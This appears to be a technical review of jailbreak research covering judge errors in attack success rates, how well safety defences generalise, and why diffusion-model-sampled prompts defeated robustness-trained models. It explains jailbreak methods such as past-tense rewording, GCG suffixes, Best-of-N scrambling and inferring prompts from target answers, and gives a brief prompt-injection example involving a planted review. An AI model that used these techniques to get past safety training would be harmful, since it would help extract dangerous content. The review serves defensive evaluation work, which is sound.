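In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which concerns attacks spread over a whole conversation, points out that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others with a similar structure. Error rates may also vary between kinds of harm and between target models. If the errors fall mostly on a few requests, they inflate the ASR less than independent errors would, for the same reason that a mixture of easy and hard requests slows the rise in real successes. But they are harder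 to remove, because the judge is likely to make the same mistake when the test is repeated.

Human checks suggest that false alarms are common among flagged answers. Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 answers that their judge had flagged. The graders agreed with the judge 59% of the time when the attack had scored only one answer, and 54% of the time when it had sampled many answers and the judge had flagged just one.

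Even so, correcting for these errors lowered the ASRs at 50 answers by no more than three percentage points, because most broken requests had several flagged answers. If each flagged answer has a 54% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is about 98%. This calculation again assumes independent errors, and if the judge wrongly flags all five answers for the same reason, they are no better evidence than one.

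*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers and finds them only slightly better than chance at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. The sample contains only answers that another judge had flagged, so it leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Accuracy over all answers would be higher, but the flagged answers determine the attack success rate (ASR). In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before a correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the ASR by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, which is too severe for requests with several flagged answers. The paper recommends collecting more than one flagged answer per request instead of stopping at the first.

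Researchers have several ways to check a judge, and each catches only some kinds of error:

- **Repeated verdicts.** Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked the same judge about each answer up to ten times. Requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful" lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points, although the attacks stayed in the same order. This removes errors caused by randomness in the judge. When the researchers turned the randomness off, the judge gave the same verdict every time, right or wrong, and the extra verdicts made no difference.
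- **A different threshold.** Many judges give a score, and the researcher decides how high it must be to count as harmful. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports that its attack did best on all six targets when averaged over the possible thresholds. But a new threshold helps only if the judge tends to score harmful answers above harmless ones, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a judge that barely did so.
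- **A second judge.** On a second set of 100 requests, SALSA's ASR against Llama-2-13b-chat was 85% according to one judge and 97% according to another. For the diffusion attack on a model trained with MixAT, changing the judge cut the ASR from 88% to 45%. A disagreement of this size shows that the exact figure is unreliable but not which judge is right. Agreement isn't conclusive either, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.
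- **Human ratings.** Four researchers rated 20 answers obtained with SALSA and 20 obtained with AmpleGCG-Plus, all from Mistral-7b, where both attacks had an ASR of 100%. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the averages were 4.26 for SALSA and 3.79 for AmpleGCG-Plus. The judge had already flagged all 40 answers, so the ratings compare the quality of successes. The sample is too small to give a precise false-alarm rate, and it includes no answers from GPT-4o, the target on which the two attacks differed most.

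### What a fair comparison requires

Published ASRs often come from very different numbers of attempts. Beyer and colleagues listed the usual settings of 17 attacks and found that the number of scored answers per request ranged from 1 to 10,000. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on ASRs that do not measure the same thing.

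A comparison at equal budget should give each attack the same number of scored answers per request and use the same requests, judge and rule for success. Answers that an attack uses as feedback while improving its prompts should count towards the budget, since the attacker could stop as soon as one of them is harmful. SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus had 100 attempts each, so their results are comparable in this respect. Rajput and Subramanyam report a 22% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-13b-chat, but GCG produces one suffix per request, and SALSA reached only 5% with one attempt.

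A comparison at equal compute should count the compute used to produce the prompts as well as the target's answers. For a learned generator, the researcher must also decide how to count the compute used in training. SALSA's generation times leave out the GCG searches that produced its training suffixes. Those searches would be decisive in an attack on a handful of requests, but would add little compute per request in an attack on thousands. When comparing target models, Beyer and colleagues also adjust for model size, because a fixed amount of compute allows more attempts against a small model.

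Comparing attacks at an equal number of attempts is more relevant when a provider limits how many prompts a user can send, while comparing them at equal compute is more relevant when attackers run the model on their own machines. Neither comparison removes the uncertainty that comes from testing a small set of requests. With 100 requests, an attack success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, however many attempts the attacker makes at each request.

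Reporting the ASR at several budgets also shows differences between defences that are hard to see when results are close to 100%. If α is 1% under one defence and 10% under another, the attacker will almost certainly succeed against both within 2,000 attempts, but at ten attempts the ASRs would be about 10% and 65%. Another option is to report how many attempts an attack needs to reach a chosen ASR. In Feng and colleagues' tests, random scrambling needed 484 attempts per request to break 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their forecast, based on 200 attempts, was 466.

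## How far does training on fixed prompts carry over to other attacks?

Safety-trained models refuse many harmful prompts that were not in their training set. An attack can differ from the training prompts in what it asks for, how it words the request, or the method that produced it. Results range from near-complete protection after training on 15 harmful requests to near-complete failure when an attacker changes the tense of a request.

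### Protection from fifteen plain requests

Some of the best evidence for carry-over comes from a defence that Obidov, Yu and colleagues introduced in *AttentionSwitch* (2026). The defence leaves the target model's weights unchanged and adjusts its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. A controller with roughly 10,000 parameters selects 20% of the heads and, for each token of the prompt, strengthens or weakens each selected head's output by a factor of up to five. The tested models have 7 to 27 billion parameters.

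Training used only 30 examples, of which 15 were harmful requests paired with refusals based on those the model already gave, and 15 were harmless requests paired with the model's original answers. The researchers then tested five open models on 2,115 new harmful prompts, 235 for each of nine attacks. One "attack" was an undisguised harmful request. The others were human-written jailbreaks, PAIR, and six methods that use the target model's gradients to optimise a string of tokens (GCG, a version of GCG that optimises one suffix for many requests, PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt and GBDA).

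In the main experiment, the harmful training examples were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG prompts. In another experiment, all 15 came from one of these families. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
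| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| GCG prompts only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| All three families | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests alone worked about as well as training on all three families. The difference of 0.14 percentage points is too small to interpret, since the judge disagreed with a human rater on about 4% of harmful prompts. Eight of the nine attacks were absent from the plain-request training, yet the rejection rate for PAIR's prompts rose from 49% without the defence to 94% with it.

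The other two columns are needed because a model that refused everything would reject every attack. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the 30 mixed examples came close to this, rejecting 96.14% of attacks but answering only about 25% of harmless requests. With AttentionSwitch, models answered nearly all harmless requests. Their over-refusal rate, measured on 250 harmless prompts with alarming phrases (such as a question about shooting a goal), was less than two percentage points above that of the undefended models.

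None of the nine attacks came from a model trained to write attack prompts. PAIR is the closest, since a language model writes its prompts, but that model follows instructions and wasn't trained to attack. GBDA uses gradient search to fit a probability distribution over tokens, but doesn't train a model to write prompts.

The rejection rates are also per prompt. If every prompt had the remaining 3.56% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts per request would succeed about 97% of the time. The figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated on a few requests. The attackers in this test also did not tailor their prompts to the defended models. When PAIR refined its prompts using the defended models' answers, the rejection rate fell from 94% to 82%. For GCG, it fell from 96% to 89%.

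The undefended models already rejected 71% of the prompts, and the training examples reused those models' refusals. AttentionSwitch may therefore work by making an existing ability more sensitive. If so, it would do less for a model that had never learned to refuse.

### Why shifted embeddings can protect against new text

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) can protect a model against text that never appeared in training if that text shifts the embeddings no further than the model has learned to withstand.

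*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* makes this precise for linear transformers. Suppose that a prompt contains N worked examples of a regression problem and the attacker can move the last M of them by up to ρ each. Let ε be the largest embedding shift used in training, σᵢ the factor by which the embedding matrix stretches the i-th direction, and σ_min the smallest of these factors. Apart from constant factors, the error under attack is at most

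(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

Larger training shifts increase the denominator of the first term. If σ_min is 1 and the matrix stays the same, doubling ε from 1 to 2 divides that term by 8.5. The bound depends on how many examples the attacker changes and how far, but not on the particular changes, so it applies even to changes the defender hasn't seen. The constant at the end doesn't shrink as ε grows, so the theorem can't guarantee an error near zero.

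This argument suits word substitutions better than paraphrases, because a paraphrase usually has a different number of tokens and shifting the original embeddings can't add or remove tokens. The researchers trained six open models with CAT and attacked them with four methods that add an optimised suffix (GCG, BEAST, GCQ and AutoDAN) and two that rewrite the request (PAIR and DeepInception, which hides it in stories within stories). They submitted each attack prompt five times, and each ASR is the share of individual answers in which the attack succeeded. The table averages the ASRs over the six models.

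| Attack | Original models | After CAT | After CAT with the stretching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 14% | 12% |
| BEAST | 49% | 12% | 11% |
| GCQ | 38% | 6% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 15% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepInception | 39% | 3% | 2% |
| PAIR | 42% | 10% | 10% |

CAT reduced the success of rewriting attacks about as much as that of suffix attacks, so it also protects against attacks that the theory doesn't cover. There were exceptions. For example, GCQ's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 5.6% to 8.0%.

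The six models became much less useful. Their average win rate against an older reference model's answers fell from 83% to 47%, and Mistral's fell from 91% to 16%. The models may therefore seem robust partly because they have become worse at carrying out any request.

Adding the penalty for uneven stretching, which should help according to the theory, gave mixed results. Vicuna's win rate rose from 37% to 65%, but PAIR's success rate on Vicuna also rose, from 8% to 16%. Llama 3.1's win rate fell from 46% to 30%. The researchers also reduced the weight on the refusal objective from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added the penalty, so the penalty may not explain all of these changes. In a separate test on two models, changing only the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

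### Surface features instead of harmful intent

A model may also learn what the attacks in its training set look like without learning what makes them harmful. If all the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones end in a string of odd symbols, a model can label the training set perfectly by looking for those symbols. It will then refuse harmless prompts that contain them, and it may answer harmful prompts that don't.

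Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such false refusals in defences against prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get an answer that the model should give to nobody. In a prompt injection, someone adds an instruction that competes with the task the developer set, often through a web page or document that the model reads. For example, if the publisher's chatbot summarises readers' reviews, someone could write a review instructing it to recommend a rival's novels. Recommending a novel is harmless, but the chatbot shouldn't follow instructions in a review. Defending against injection therefore requires working out whose instruction to follow, rather than recognising harm as a jailbreak defence must.

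Li and colleagues tested two fine-tuning defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral. They also tested five external filters that inspect prompts before they reach the model. Every test prompt was harmless, so any refusal was a mistake. They looked for three shortcuts: refusing text because it comes late in a prompt, refusing because of particular words, and performing badly on topics missing from the training data.

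A test of position put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without the defence, it refused 4% of the second questions. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1% of first questions and 90% of second ones. The effect was smaller in some other combinations, but the defended models always did worse on second questions. An unrelated second task resembles an injected instruction, so these models may be reacting to the extra task as much as to its position.

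The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues compared ordinary harmless prompts with 113 others that contained words common in attacks. Two external filters had refusal rates 40 and 49 percentage points higher on the prompts with trigger words. The four fine-tuned models refused at most 16% of those prompts, and one refused none. Other differences between the two sets of prompts could account for some of the increase. A better-controlled test removed the trigger words from the same prompts. One filter's refusal rate fell from 54% to 24%, but the filter with the 49-point increase still refused 48%, down from 59%.

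To test unfamiliar topics, the researchers measured accuracy on MMLU and two other exams, in science and mathematics. Llama 3's average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. But they did not test familiar topics for comparison, and most of these averages match those from the two-question prompts, where refusing the second question lowers the score. On questions that came first, the defended Llama 3 models lost only three or four points. The drop may therefore be largely due to the position of the questions rather than their topics.

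The study suggests that fine-tuning can teach shortcuts, most clearly ones based on position. It did not measure how many attacks the defences miss, so it can't show that an attacker could exploit the shortcuts.

### The past-tense jailbreak

Some attacks succeed because safety training was too narrow. Jailbreak research calls this "mismatched generalization", which *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes as the use of inputs that are familiar from pretraining but poorly covered by safety training. Its example is a harmful request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

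In 2024, simply putting harmful requests in the past tense was often enough to get around refusal training. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each of 100 harmful requests as a question about how people did such things in the past. The attack prompts were sampled from a model that had not been trained to attack, and they were all of this one kind. With 20 attempts per request, the ASR was 88% on GPT-4o, compared with 1% for the direct requests. It was 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% on Llama 3 8B. A single attempt gave 57% on GPT-4o, so repeated sampling explains only part of the increase. A second judge gave lower figures, including 65% for GPT-4o with 20 attempts.

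Changing the verb tense of requests also defeated R2D2, raising the attack success rate from 23% to 98%. R2D2 had been adversarially trained against GCG, a well-known and elaborate attack, and resisted it. GPT-4o was also vulnerable to the tense change, although GCG suffixes made on another model succeeded on only 1% of requests, according to the second judge.

Questions about the future were less effective than questions about the past, with an attack success rate of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may have contained more requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as less harmful.

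They then repaired the weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning the model on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on the other 50 requests. They also mixed ordinary conversations into the training data to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | ASR with past-tense requests | Over-refusal |
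|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests it had not seen, but complete protection came with many more false refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve this trade-off.

The newest models in the study, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, reason at length before answering and were taught the company's safety policies during training. The past-tense attack still reached ASRs of 84% and 78% respectively, although many of the answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker. The filters OpenAI had placed in front of these models blocked 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. All of the models in the study are now old, so the figures don't show how well current ones resist the attack. In 2026, however, Hu and colleagues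 still listed the past tense among the simple changes that get past models trained to resist attacks.

### Filters that detect jailbreaks but miss plain requests

External filters can also learn too narrowly. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised filters with general language models that were simply asked to label each prompt as harmful or benign. The tests, from early 2025, used 330 plain harmful requests and 4,165 jailbreak versions of harmful requests.

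LLM Guard flagged 80% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the plain harmful requests, while Prompt Guard flagged 55% and 5%. The paper's summary table appears to swap the labels for these two rates, but its breakdown by type of harm shows which is which. GPT-4 flagged about 87% of both jailbreaks and plain requests, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. It had a slight advantage because the researchers had used it to help label the data.

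The makers of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard designed them to detect attacks, not harmful topics, so low scores on plain requests are not an entirely fair measure of these filters. But both also failed on attacks that use simple encodings such as Base64. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that these products match patterns from known jailbreaks and that detecting new ones requires the broad abilities of a general model.

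Even a general model sometimes answers prompts that it can identify as harmful. In up to 30% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a prompt that it had labelled harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large did so in over 50%. This may help to explain why 15 examples were enough for AttentionSwitch, since a model that can already identify disguised requests as harmful only has to learn to refuse them.

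### Training against more than one harmful answer

A defence can also simulate only a narrow range of harmful behaviour during training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) usually searches for a shift in the hidden activations that makes the model give one prescribed harmful answer, but real jailbreaks can produce many kinds of answer, such as a role-play, a program or a reply in another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that LAT protects poorly against kinds of behaviour it never simulates.

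Their method adds 64 different shifts at an early layer, one at a time, and measures how each changes the activations at a later layer, averaged over several harmful requests. These average changes form the columns of a matrix C. The method adjusts the shifts to maximise the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values, rather than to produce a prescribed answer. The nuclear norm is large when the changes are strong and different from one another. For two changes of length 1, it is 2 if they are at right angles and about 1.41 if they are identical. The model then learns to refuse under all 64 shifts.

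Chen and colleagues compared the new method with four earlier defences on three open models and seven attacks, scoring how harmful the answers were (lower is better). The earlier defences transferred well to translated requests, reducing the score on Qwen2.5 7B from 15.8 to about 6. On CodeChameleon, which disguises requests with code, they reduced it only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2, while the new method reduced it to 6.3. The other two models showed the same contrast. One of the earlier defences trained on varied prompts from a diffusion language model but kept the harmful answers fixed, and it did no better on CodeChameleon than the other three.

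With the new method, Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 5.6% to 12.5%, compared with between 15.4% and 21.5% under the earlier defences. On Mistral, three of the four earlier defences led to fewer such refusals than the new method did.

In another experiment on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 shifts worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single shift aimed at one answer. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that variety matters more than number. But they did not try 64 similar shifts, so the improvement over a single shift could come from variety or just from using more shifts. They also acknowledge that adding a fixed shift explores only a small region around the model's normal activations, and real jailbreaks may move the activations outside that region.

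### New requests, new wordings and new methods

Protection carries over best to new requests worded in the same style as the training prompts. After training on 15 plain requests, AttentionSwitch rejected 99% of new plain requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on past-tense versions of 50 requests, learned to refuse past-tense versions of 50 others. In both cases the training and test requests came from similar sources. The circuit-breaker experiments gave weaker results when the new requests belonged to an unrelated category of harm.

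Results are most uneven for new wordings. A defence can fail more often against a change of tense, which alters only a few words, than against a translation, which alters nearly all of them. This may be because the change of tense affects the apparent purpose of the request. A translated request for instructions is still plainly a request for instructions, while a question about how people once did something could come from a historian. The summaries of o1-preview's reasoning fit this explanation. They often mention that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the model went on to answer because the request was about history. CodeChameleon works differently, by obscuring the request itself.

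Suffix attacks such as GCG leave the original request intact, which may be why training on plain requests protects against them so well. In the AttentionSwitch tests, PAIR and the human-written jailbreaks, which rewrite the request or surround it with misleading context, got past this training most often. Similarly, *MetaDefense* (2025) reports that when attackers fine-tuned the target model, earlier defences stopped direct requests but not the same requests inside an unfamiliar template.

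Whether protection carries over to another attack depends less on whether the method is new than on what its prompts look like. Six of the nine attacks on AttentionSwitch were gradient searches that produce similar strings, so it is unsurprising that protection against one extends to the others. Resistance to a list of methods is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the next one, and some models trained for robustness withstand five attacks but fail against a sixth. The same holds for learned generators, including those that defenders use for tuning. A defence that resists GCG might also resist SALSA, whose generator learned from GCG suffixes, but still fail against a generator that disguises the purpose of the request.

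## Why did prompts from a diffusion model defeat robustness-trained models?

Prompts sampled from a diffusion language model produced some of the worst results for robustness training. In the main study, they drew harmful answers to between 88 and 100 of 100 requests from three robustness-trained versions of Llama 3 8B. The proposed explanation is that the prompts resemble ordinary text that many models have learned from, and that robustness training missed much of it. Later tests support part of this explanation but also suggest that a lenient judge inflated the results.

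### Inferring a prompt from an answer

An attacker who wants a particular answer y needs a prompt x that leads to it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a given prompt came before the answer:

p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y).

A prompt scores highly if people write it often or if it reliably leads to the target answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations about a detective novel begin by asking who killed the colonel, and only 2 of the replies name the gardener, because most people don't want to spoil the ending. Another 10 conversations begin by asking whom the inspector arrested in the last chapter, and 6 of those replies name the gardener. If no other reply names him, the question about the arrest accounts for 6 of the 8 that do, although it opens only 1% of all conversations. Working back from the answer can therefore find rare questions that often lead to it.

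An ordinary left-to-right model gives p(y | x), the probability of an answer y given a prompt x, and one trained on whole conversations also gives p(x). But p(y) is a sum over every possible prompt, and there are far too many prompts to compute it. The model could write prompts at random and keep those followed by the chosen answer, but an exact answer of several words would almost never appear.

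A diffusion language model can sample approximately from p(x | y) without computing the sum, because its training includes reconstructing the beginning of a text from the end.

### Results on three robustness-trained models

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues published *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* in November 2025 and revised it a year later. The revised study uses LLaDA-MoE, an open diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters. Without access to the target models, the researchers sampled 2,000 prompts from LLaDA-MoE for each of the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring above 0.5 counted as harmful.

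The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on versions of Llama 3 8B trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), circuit breakers and MixAT. PGD searches for a suffix using gradients, and AutoDAN modifies jailbreaks written by people. The researchers optimised the first four attacks on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, and all six were produced without access to the robustness-trained models.

| Attack | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
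|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| PGD | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Diffusion sampling | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Diffusion sampling also beat the first four attacks when the researchers optimised those four directly on each target. Averaged over all thresholds for the judge's score, its ASR was 78% against LAT, 75% against circuit breakers and 66% against MixAT, while the best of the four reached 18%, 21% and 2%. Best-of-N came much closer on circuit breakers, with 60%.

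Hu and colleagues, from the same research group, measured attack success rates of 94%, 92% and 77% on the same three defences. When they instead sampled many answers to the unchanged requests, the rates were 1%, 13% and 1%, so random variation in the target's answers explains little of the attack's success.

### GPT-5 and a newer model

Lüdke and colleagues also tested the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, with reasoning set to the minimum and answers limited to 256 tokens. With 100 prompts per request, the ASR was 53% for diffusion sampling, 13% for Best-of-N, 4% for GCG and 1% for PGD. The GCG and PGD suffixes came from searches on Llama 3 8B. If every request were equally hard, the 53% ASR would mean that about one diffusion-sampled prompt in 133 succeeded.

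The 53% figure comes from the first version of the study and did not change in the revision. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the generator was LLaDA 8B, an older model trained on less text than LLaDA-MoE. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues later found a bug in the original attack code (*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, 2026), and Lüdke and colleagues have since fixed it. The GPT-5 test may have been run before the fix.

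Limbach and colleagues tested the corrected attack on a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with its reasoning set to low. The model's provider runs an undisclosed filter that rejects some requests. With 128 attempts per request and a stricter threshold of 0.8, the attack's success rate was 27.5%, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. These percentages appear to be based on the 40 requests that the paper set aside for testing, which would mean the two attacks differ by only two requests. The stricter threshold and the filter rule out a direct comparison with the GPT-5 result.

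These researchers did not test newer models from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming, and they avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

The open models in the main study have at most 8 billion parameters, so its results might apply only to small targets. Limbach and colleagues found some effect of size in Qwen 2.5. At the usual threshold of 0.5, diffusion sampling had an ASR of 99% on the 7-billion-parameter version and 98% on the 32-billion-parameter version, but at 0.8 the rates were 68% and 55%. Neither version had robustness training, so the comparison doesn't show how well a large robustness-trained model would resist these attacks.

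### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Lüdke and colleagues attribute their results to weaknesses that models share because they learn from similar text. Hu and colleagues define such prompts by adding up the probability that a prompt x occurs together with each harmful answer y:

H(x) = Σ p(x, y), summed over all harmful answers.

A prompt is called data-specific if H(x) is high in real language. Models trained on mostly the same text should then give it similar values of H, so the prompt should transfer between them. A question about the past is a plausible example. A model-specific prompt has a low H in real language but a high H for one model, and usually fails on others. A GCG suffix made of odd symbols is a plausible example.

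H combines how common a prompt is with how often it leads to harm. A plain harmful request may therefore count as data-specific because people write it often, even though every safety-trained model may refuse it. So a high H in real language is not enough for an attack to succeed; the target's safety training must also have missed that kind of prompt.

### Surrogate and target fidelity

Lüdke and colleagues connect shared data to the success rate through two assumptions. Surrogate fidelity means that, for the chosen answer, the diffusion model's prompts are within a total variation distance of ε₁ from those in real language. Target fidelity means that the target's answers to any prompt are within a distance of ε₂ from those in real language.

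Suppose that a prompt succeeds if the target's answers to it have an average harm score of at least τ. Let Q(t) be the share of real prompts leading to the chosen answer whose average score in real language is at least t. Then the per-sample success probability satisfies

α ≥ Q(τ + ε₂) − ε₁.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the target's average score for any prompt is at most ε₂ below the average in real language. Every prompt that scores at least τ + ε₂ in real language therefore scores at least τ on the target. The probability that the generator writes such a prompt is at most ε₁ below the probability in real language. For example, if τ = 0.5, ε₂ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.2 and 30% of real prompts score at least 0.7, then α is at least 10%. By the repeated-draw formula, the probability that at least one of 50 prompts succeeds would then be at least 99%.

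Safety training deliberately makes the target's answers differ from those in real language. If ordinary text complies with some request 90% of the time and the target always refuses it, ε₂ is at least 0.9 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Lüdke and colleagues reply that training eliminates some successful prompts but not all, and that the measured ASR shows how easily the generator finds the rest. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence that the attack works on robustness-trained models comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

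The proof would also work with a weaker assumption, because it needs the target to resemble real language only on the prompts that Q counts. A defence that changed only the answers to familiar requests could satisfy this assumption and remain easy to attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed question whether a diffusion model gives reliable probabilities for the prompts behind harmful answers, since developers often filter harmful material out of pretraining data. The high attack success rates suggest that LLaDA learned enough to generate effective prompts for the JailbreakBench requests, but this may not hold for rarer harms.

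### Transfer between models

The most direct way to test whether models share weaknesses is to try attacks made on one model against others. GCG suffixes optimised on Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 70% on that model but only 0% to 7% on its robustness-trained versions. Hu and colleagues tried attacks made on Llama 3 8B against five other models, including the LAT and circuit-breaker versions, and found that diffusion-sampled prompts transferred much better than those from GCG or Best-of-N.

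The division into two kinds of prompt is less clear for ordinary models. The same GCG suffixes had an ASR of 72% on Qwen 2.5 7B, slightly higher than on the model used to make them. Hu and colleagues also class Best-of-N as model-specific. Its randomly scrambled text is unnatural, but it isn't fitted to any model, and it broke all three ordinary targets on every request.

Lüdke and colleagues also tested whether information about a particular target improves the attack, by steering the diffusion model towards prompts for which the target assigned a high probability to the harmful answer. At equal compute, this worked no better than drawing more prompts without steering. That fits the idea that the same prompts work against different models, although unsteered prompts already succeeded so often that there was little room for improvement.

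### Natural wording and training on more text

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. The diffusion-sampled prompts had about the same perplexity as harmless conversations, ordinary prompts written by people and the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench. This fits the claim that the prompts are likely in real language. But the plain requests also have low perplexity, and the robustness-trained models refuse nearly all of them, so natural wording can't be the whole explanation. Limbach and colleagues also found exceptions, since some prompts from an untrained generator, such as strings of repeated line breaks, had very high perplexity.

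Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that low perplexity doesn't show that prompts would get past modern filters. Limbach and colleagues later tested this by combining the circuit-breaker model with PolyGuard, a filter that checks both prompts and answers. The filter lowered diffusion sampling's attack success rate from 84% to 69% at the usual threshold and from 29% to 16% at the stricter one.

If surrogate fidelity matters, diffusion models trained on more text should make better attackers. Lüdke and colleagues compared three:

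| Generator | Training tokens | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The order is as predicted, but nearly all the improvement comes between Dream and LLaDA 8B. Dream began as a left-to-right model and became a diffusion model only later, which Lüdke and colleagues give as a second reason for its weakness. One LLaDA model was trained on nearly nine times as much text as the other, but the ASR was only 2 to 8 points higher, which could be chance with 100 requests. The models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

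Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions, made diffusion models much worse at generating attacks. Lüdke and colleagues think it removes their ability to infer prompts from answers. The drop in performance is more direct evidence that this ability matters than the comparison by training data. They suggest that developers could release only instruction-tuned versions.

### Did the attack just have more attempts?

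Best-of-N also had 2,000 prompts per request in the main study, so the number of attempts can't explain why it reached only 6% on the LAT model while diffusion sampling reached 98%. But PAIR had only 20 attempts, which might explain some of the gap between it and diffusion sampling. The study's efficiency comparison can't rule this out, because it includes the compute used to make the prompts but not the compute used to run the target model on them.

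Limbach and colleagues gave each attack 512 attempts per request. For PAIR, these were all separate first attempts, so it worked much like a sampled attack. They targeted models trained with LAT, circuit breakers and continuous adversarial training (CAT). The table combines their two sets of JailbreakBench requests, 100 in all, and gives the ASR at a threshold of 0.5, then at 0.8.

| Attack | LAT | Circuit breakers | CAT |
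|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 48%, 10% | 5%, 0% | 7%, 1% |
| Best-of-N | 0%, 0% | 55%, 8% | 0%, 0% |
| PAIR | 68%, 8% | 48%, 8% | 78%, 16% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 86%, 28% | 57%, 15% | 95%, 43% |
| Diffusion sampling | 79%, 19% | 84%, 29% | 71%, 16% |

PAIR was much stronger with more attempts. With its standard 90, its attack success rates at the lower threshold were 40%, 27% and 46% on the three models. Part of the difference in the main study therefore came from giving PAIR fewer attempts. Diffusion sampling did best only on circuit breakers, while Jailbreak-R1 did best on the other two models.

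Inferring prompts from answers is therefore one way to find these weaknesses. Language models that write attacks in the ordinary direction can find them too. PAIR, Jailbreak-R1 and diffusion sampling all write mostly natural language, and each succeeded on about half or more of the requests for every model at the lower threshold. GCG and Best-of-N, which produce unnatural text, each failed almost completely on two of the three models. This supports the broader claim that robustness training did not cover natural wordings, but makes diffusion models less central to the explanation.

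### Did the prompts drift from the original requests?

A generator might succeed by drifting away from the original request. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which presents a competing attack, argues that natural-sounding jailbreaks work only by softening the request until the model answers a harmless question. Hu and colleagues measured more variety in diffusion-sampled prompts than in those from GCG or Best-of-N, which could reflect either wide coverage of possible attacks or drift from the request.

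Lüdke and colleagues checked whether rewording alone could explain the results. They had two ordinary language models write 2,000 paraphrases of each request, with instructions to keep its purpose unchanged. Paraphrases from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had ASRs of 34% on LAT, 28% on circuit breakers and 12% on MixAT. The model refused to paraphrase many requests, so they also used an uncensored version, whose paraphrases reached 59%, 41% and 20%.

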